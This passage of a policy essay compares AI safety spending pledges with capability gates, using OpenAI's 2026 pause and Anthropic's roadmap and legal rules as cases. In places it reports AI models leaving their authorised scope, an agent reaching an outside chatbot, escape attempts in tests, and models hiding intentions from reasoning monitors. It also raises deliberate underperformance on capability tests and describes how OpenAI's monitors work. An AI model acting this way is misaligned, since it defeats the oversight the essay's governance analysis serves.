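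| Around 25 September | Pause other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Incidents, including an agent that reached an outside chatbot during training |
| 28 September | Shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The causes are partly linked. The July attack gave OpenAI reason to worry about its models' behaviour, but it also showed what they could do, and several outside experts took it as evidence of Critical capability. Without the attack, OpenAI might have judged Astra more leniently or more slowly.

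Even so, the capability threshold mainly led to restrictions on one use of a product. An incident prompted the decision to stop training in September. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). That finding concerns how the model tends to behave, so a model with the same abilities and better behaviour could have gone on sale, as the original Astra had.

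The new precautions also required a lot of computing power. The Next Web put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, far above the roughly 1% that Anthropic reported for its latest classifiers. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was coincidentally also 20%, but that was a share of the compute secured by a certain date, not an addition to the compute used to run models.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI confirmed in November that it was pausing internal training or holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that the new requirements slowed its releases. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a serious delay. It is weaker evidence that a written capability gate will make a developer accept one, because no numerical threshold required OpenAI's September pause or determined when it should end.

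That makes the end of the suspension hard to verify. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The November post describes teams of its strongest models constantly trying to escape from its research systems, so at least some work with those models was under way by then. Around the start of December, OpenAI referred to the suspension as a past decision that had hurt it competitively, and said it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It does not appear to have announced when full training resumed.

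It is also unclear whether OpenAI has published its revised Preparedness Framework. The Next Web reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but as of 9 November the latest entries on the company's page of *Safety* announcements did not include a new version. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for complying with laws, which overlaps with the older document but does not replace it. For at least two months after declaring a model Critical, OpenAI seems to have relied on a framework it had already decided to change, supplemented by new procedures announced in separate posts.

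### A pause without a promise

Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its commitment to do so. It delayed the start of training for its next model and stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays".

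Defenders of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic slowed down without a binding promise to do so. The delay also partly answers Mowshowitz, who did not expect one. But waiting six weeks before starting training is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause, possibly of several years, that Karnofsky thought the old policy would require. It does not test whether Anthropic would stop for as long as it took to build safeguards against state-backed thieves.

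Investors reacted better than the argument about competitive costs would predict. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the price jumped on news of the delay. A single day's price is poor evidence, because investors were also reacting to other news and the delay was short. Anthropic also had less to lose because its main competitor had slowed down too by then. In terms of the game above, the two companies were closer to a joint pause than in February, though neither had promised one.

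A voluntary delay has the same weakness as the September pause at OpenAI. The company chooses when the delay starts, how long it lasts and what counts as enough progress, so outsiders have no standard for objecting if the company ends it early.

### How broken promises come to light

The two best-known retreats became public in different ways. About ten months after OpenAI pledged computing power, former insiders disclosed anonymously that the company had failed to provide it. Anthropic published its change on the day it took effect, and Karnofsky wrote thousands of words explaining it. This difference does not by itself show that gates are more transparent than budgets.

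But this compares two different kinds of failure. OpenAI failed to carry out a promise whose wording had not changed, whereas Anthropic changed the wording of its promise. It would be fairer to compare failures of the same kind.

| | The company changes the promise | The company falls short in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending pledge | OpenAI told senators in 2024 that the 20% covered safety work across the company over several years | The Superalignment team's shortage became public after ten months, through unnamed sources |
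| Capability gate | Anthropic published version 3.0 with a detailed explanation | Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors' platforms for eleven months, as it later disclosed |

In both cases on the right-hand side, outsiders found out late, though the classifier gap may not have breached the policy as written. Under either kind of commitment, outsiders can't easily see shortfalls in practice, because the evidence is inside the company.

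A published revision may not attract much attention either. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy widened its security standard's exclusion for insiders shortly before Claude Opus 4 launched. The change was public, but it drew far less notice than the rewrite the following February.

Regardless of these particular cases, a gate has the advantage of being easier for the public to check than a safety budget. It applies to a model launch, which is public and usually accompanied by a technical report. The critics of GPT-5.3-Codex could compare OpenAI's announcements about the model with the framework's requirements and object within the month. When a developer refuses a safety team's request for chips, there is no comparable public event.

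This advantage disappears if the developer stops publishing its evaluations, or if the important decisions concern models it never releases. It also depends on the people who run the gate. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders could not settle the question by reading the framework, just as they could not have learned the Superalignment team's allocation from the 2023 announcement.

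Better reporting could also make it easier to see whether a company is keeping a spending pledge. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, a shortfall would have been visible within three months. For both kinds of commitment, outside evaluators with real access could find problems that companies miss or prefer not to mention. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to what employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

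## Rules that combine thresholds with required resources

A developer can adopt both a safety budget and a capability gate, and some of the best-known proposals ask for both. Bengio and colleagues call for capability gates in the same paper that asks for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They want major AI companies to promptly publish detailed if-then commitments that are open to independent scrutiny.

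The money would pay for unfinished research and would come from public funders as well as companies. The if-then commitments would apply until governments complete their regulations, and regulators would then use the best commitments to set standards for every developer. The paper also proposes government rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Stuart Russell, one of its authors, says in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that the paper calls for strict regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry. His description is a little stronger than the text, which includes voluntary commitments as an interim measure.

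Part of the budget would also improve the gate by paying for better tests of dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect such tests to allow a smaller margin below the threshold. In the earlier example of 100 models, the cautious rule held back 40 harmless models, 38 of them because their results were unclear. If better tests cleared 30 of those 38, the rule would hold back only 10 harmless models and as many dangerous ones as before.

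### Monitoring that costs a fifth

A gate can also create a safety budget, because safeguards cost money to run. The clearest example is the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

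OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though this varies a lot between tasks. (Inference means running a model, not adjusting its weights.) The table compares this with the 20% the company pledged in 2023.

| | Pledge of July 2023 | Monitoring requirement of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of what | The compute OpenAI had secured by that date | The inference compute being monitored |
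| Trigger | None | A model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, or Astra uses tools at all |
| What it pays for | Research on controlling superintelligent AI | A particular safeguard |
| If the company grows | The amount stays fixed | The cost grows with the monitored work |
| If the safety work becomes cheaper | The company still owes the compute | The cost falls |

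For every 100 units of monitored work, OpenAI needs about 20 more units for the monitors. Unmonitored work requires no extra units. At that rate, a company that uses 1,000 units and monitors 200 of them needs 40 more for monitoring, or 4% of its original total. If its models improve until 800 of the 1,000 units need monitoring, it needs 160 more. The safety team does not have to ask for a larger budget, because the requirement already covers the extra work.

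Outsiders cannot work out what share of OpenAI's total compute the 20% represents. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors. A spokesperson said that customers would not be charged for the monitoring. The safety benefit depends on how well the monitors work. The same article cites OpenAI's earlier finding that monitoring a model's reasoning does not stop all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intentions. Research on that problem needs separate funding.

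OpenAI's threshold also led to a shift in computing power that was not planned in any budget. After the finding about Astra on 7 August, the company required more secure environments for the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. The total allocation would have stayed the same if Astra-class models had previously used a little under a quarter of the chips.

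So the gate held back the riskiest work but didn't require OpenAI to use the freed chips for safety. OpenAI did prioritize safety and alignment work when moving to the new environments, but that was a separate decision. A rule combining a gate with a budget could have specified how to use the chips.

### Public goals with dates

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety work that the company intends to finish, mostly with target dates. It is neither a budget nor a gate. Anthropic introduced the roadmap when it dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) intends it as a forcing function like the old policy, and hopes that other developers will publish their own goals.

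By 19 October 2026, the roadmap had a mixed record. Its current page and an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), show what happened to each goal.

| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| First phase of a prototype for extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
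| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution, the document describing how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some tests less extensive than planned |
| Internal jailbreak-finding that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
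| Broad improvement of internal security | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Missing a date does not stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) says the goals are "not hard commitments" and that the company will grade its progress openly. The roadmap page adds that Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

The record of changes is useful even without a penalty. In May, Anthropic postponed the extreme-security prototype by four and a half months to use the same resources for broad security improvements, which it thought would do more good sooner. Neither a gate nor an annual figure for safety spending would have revealed that choice, since the total spent may not have changed.

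The policy also commits resources to some of this work once models reach a capability threshold, but it sets no amount. For models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic says it will "resource and complete" ambitious security projects, and keep and analyse records of its critical development work.

The roadmap ties its goals to calendar dates, but capabilities may advance on a different schedule. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems will reach that threshold as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for the broad security improvements is 1 July. The roadmap does not require Anthropic to delay models that reach the threshold before those improvements are finished.

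When the policy came out, Mowshowitz found the roadmap mostly very high-level, with some good details, and saw nothing in it likely to constrain Anthropic in an important way. Williams and Freund think the roadmap makes the company's plans easier to judge, but they suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals, though they do not propose a number. They expect this to cost relatively little and make the company more accountable.

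The postponement in May shows the risk of setting such a minimum too narrowly. If Anthropic had promised a fixed number of staff for the prototype, it could not have moved them to work it considered more urgent. A minimum for security as a whole would have allowed the move but still kept managers from moving the staff to product development. Anthropic's earlier expectation that 5% to 10% of its employees would work on security and related areas had roughly that form.

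### Minimum shares that change with capability

Some outside proposals make the size of the safety budget depend on what models can do. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have the American government require each leading company to use at least 25% of its compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' internal models and adjust the minimums accordingly. Under an ordinary capability threshold, such measurements would instead determine which safeguards a model needs.

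Because safety research is hard to tell from capability research, the proposal would require companies to publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code from research using the compute they counted as safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

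Publication rules might also lead a company to keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the publication rules until they worked, then raise the minimum.

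A company might also make its models underperform on the capability tests to avoid stricter minimums. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's research. Its plan still depends on good capability tests, but a wrong result would change the minimum percentage rather than clear a dangerous model outright.

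The group would ultimately prefer a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Reserving a fixed share of compute for safety slows development mostly in its early stages, when the group thinks extra time is worth less. Unlike a risk limit, it also gives a company no reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving, or to choose a safer but more expensive design.

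But the group lists weaknesses in the risk limit that a spending minimum could partly offset. Assessors who estimate the risk over the coming months may not reward research that takes several years to produce results. Companies would also press assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use subjective judgements to punish a particular company. A minimum share of spending applies equally to every company, and auditors can measure spending more easily than risk.

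Gan's economic model also gives some support for taking the compute mainly from capability research. Gan notes that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, it is better in the model to take extra safety compute from capability research, even if customers could immediately use all the chips freed when that research ended.

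The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a looser combination. The government would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or helping society withstand misuse. The proposal covers where freed resources could go, which OpenAI's gate left open when it freed Astra's chips. But a company could respond by serving more customers and leave its safety budget unchanged.

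Setting and checking thresholds costs the government money as well. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop guidelines for these risks, and recommends funding it with at least $84 million a year. Without staff to check thresholds, officials would have to rely on the companies' own measurements.

### From Seoul to state law

The best-known international promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, combines thresholds with resources. Leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. A company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors,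 so it doesn't have to use a capability threshold.

In two other clauses, the signatories also promised to "continually invest" in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out the commitments. The document does not specify an amount or a way to decide what is sufficient. An understaffed team could be evidence that a company had broken this promise, but the company could always reply that it considered the staff adequate.

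The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar but more detailed. Signatories define levels of risk, largely in terms of what a model can do, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also promise appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, for the people responsible for managing risk, though again the code sets no minimum. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

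California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether they are adequate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework. Neither law sets a minimum for safety spending. Williams and Freund trace both laws and the European rules to voluntary frameworks that companies had already written.

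These laws mainly add a penalty for ignoring a published promise. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Keeping a gate cost $560 million in the earlier example, so a company that cared only about money would worry more about the publicity than the fine. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. If that company had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine at that maximum would be $375 million, which together with damage to its reputation might be enough to make it keep the gate.

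SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets it choose most of what the framework promises. A developer that makes a major change must publish the new version and justify the change. Such a rule allows changes like Anthropic's open withdrawal of its commitment to pause. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so its promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary unless a compliance document repeats them or a law requires the same thing.

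Audits can reveal breaches that a regulator would otherwise miss and so could not fine. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require a full independent audit. An auditor with access to computing records and test results could check a spending pledge and a capability threshold in the same visit, by confirming that the safety team received its chips and that the required classifiers were running on every platform. Anthropic's classifiers were not running on every platform for eleven months.

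### Who should pay for what

The arguments for each kind of commitment suggest that they suit different work. Capability thresholds suit known dangers that can be tested for, especially when adequate safeguards already exist or are within reach. Reserved funding suits work that no upcoming launch makes urgent, such as developing better tests and new safeguards and searching for unidentified dangers. Public goals with deadlines suit projects that need many departments to cooperate.

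A company that combined a safety budget with a capability threshold would have to count the compute used to run safeguards separately from the compute used for safety research. Suppose it uses 1,000 units of compute and must use at least 5%, or 50 units, for safety. If it monitors 300 units of risky work, and monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the work itself, monitoring takes 60 units. If the rule counted those units toward the minimum, the company would meet it without doing any safety research. As models became more dangerous and needed more monitoring, the minimum would protect research less.

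Combining the two commitments also does not resolve the hardest conflict between them, which arises when a model crosses a threshold and nobody can build the required safeguards. A threshold commitment makes the company stop, while a safety budget funds more research but lets the company continue. Whatever the size of the budget, someone still has to decide whether the company may release the model during that research.

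A practical objection is that each new rule gives the same people more paperwork. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Suppose each report takes 20 person-months and the company has 60 safety staff, who together work 720 person-months a year. Two reports a year would take less than 6% of their time and four would take about 11%. Quarterly summaries for California and a separate report for the EU would add to that. Requiring a minimum number of safety staff would not solve the problem if time spent on reports counted towards the minimum.

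Mandatory checks can also stop being useful. Anthropic ran an oversight process on samples of its training data to see whether they were consistent with Claude's constitution. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. If a law had required the check, staff would have had to keep doing it. A company could use the same argument to drop a check that was merely inconvenient, which is a reason to have an outsider review the decision.

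Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting one assessment for several purposes. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports already contain broadly the information that California expects in its quarterly reports and the EU expects under its code.
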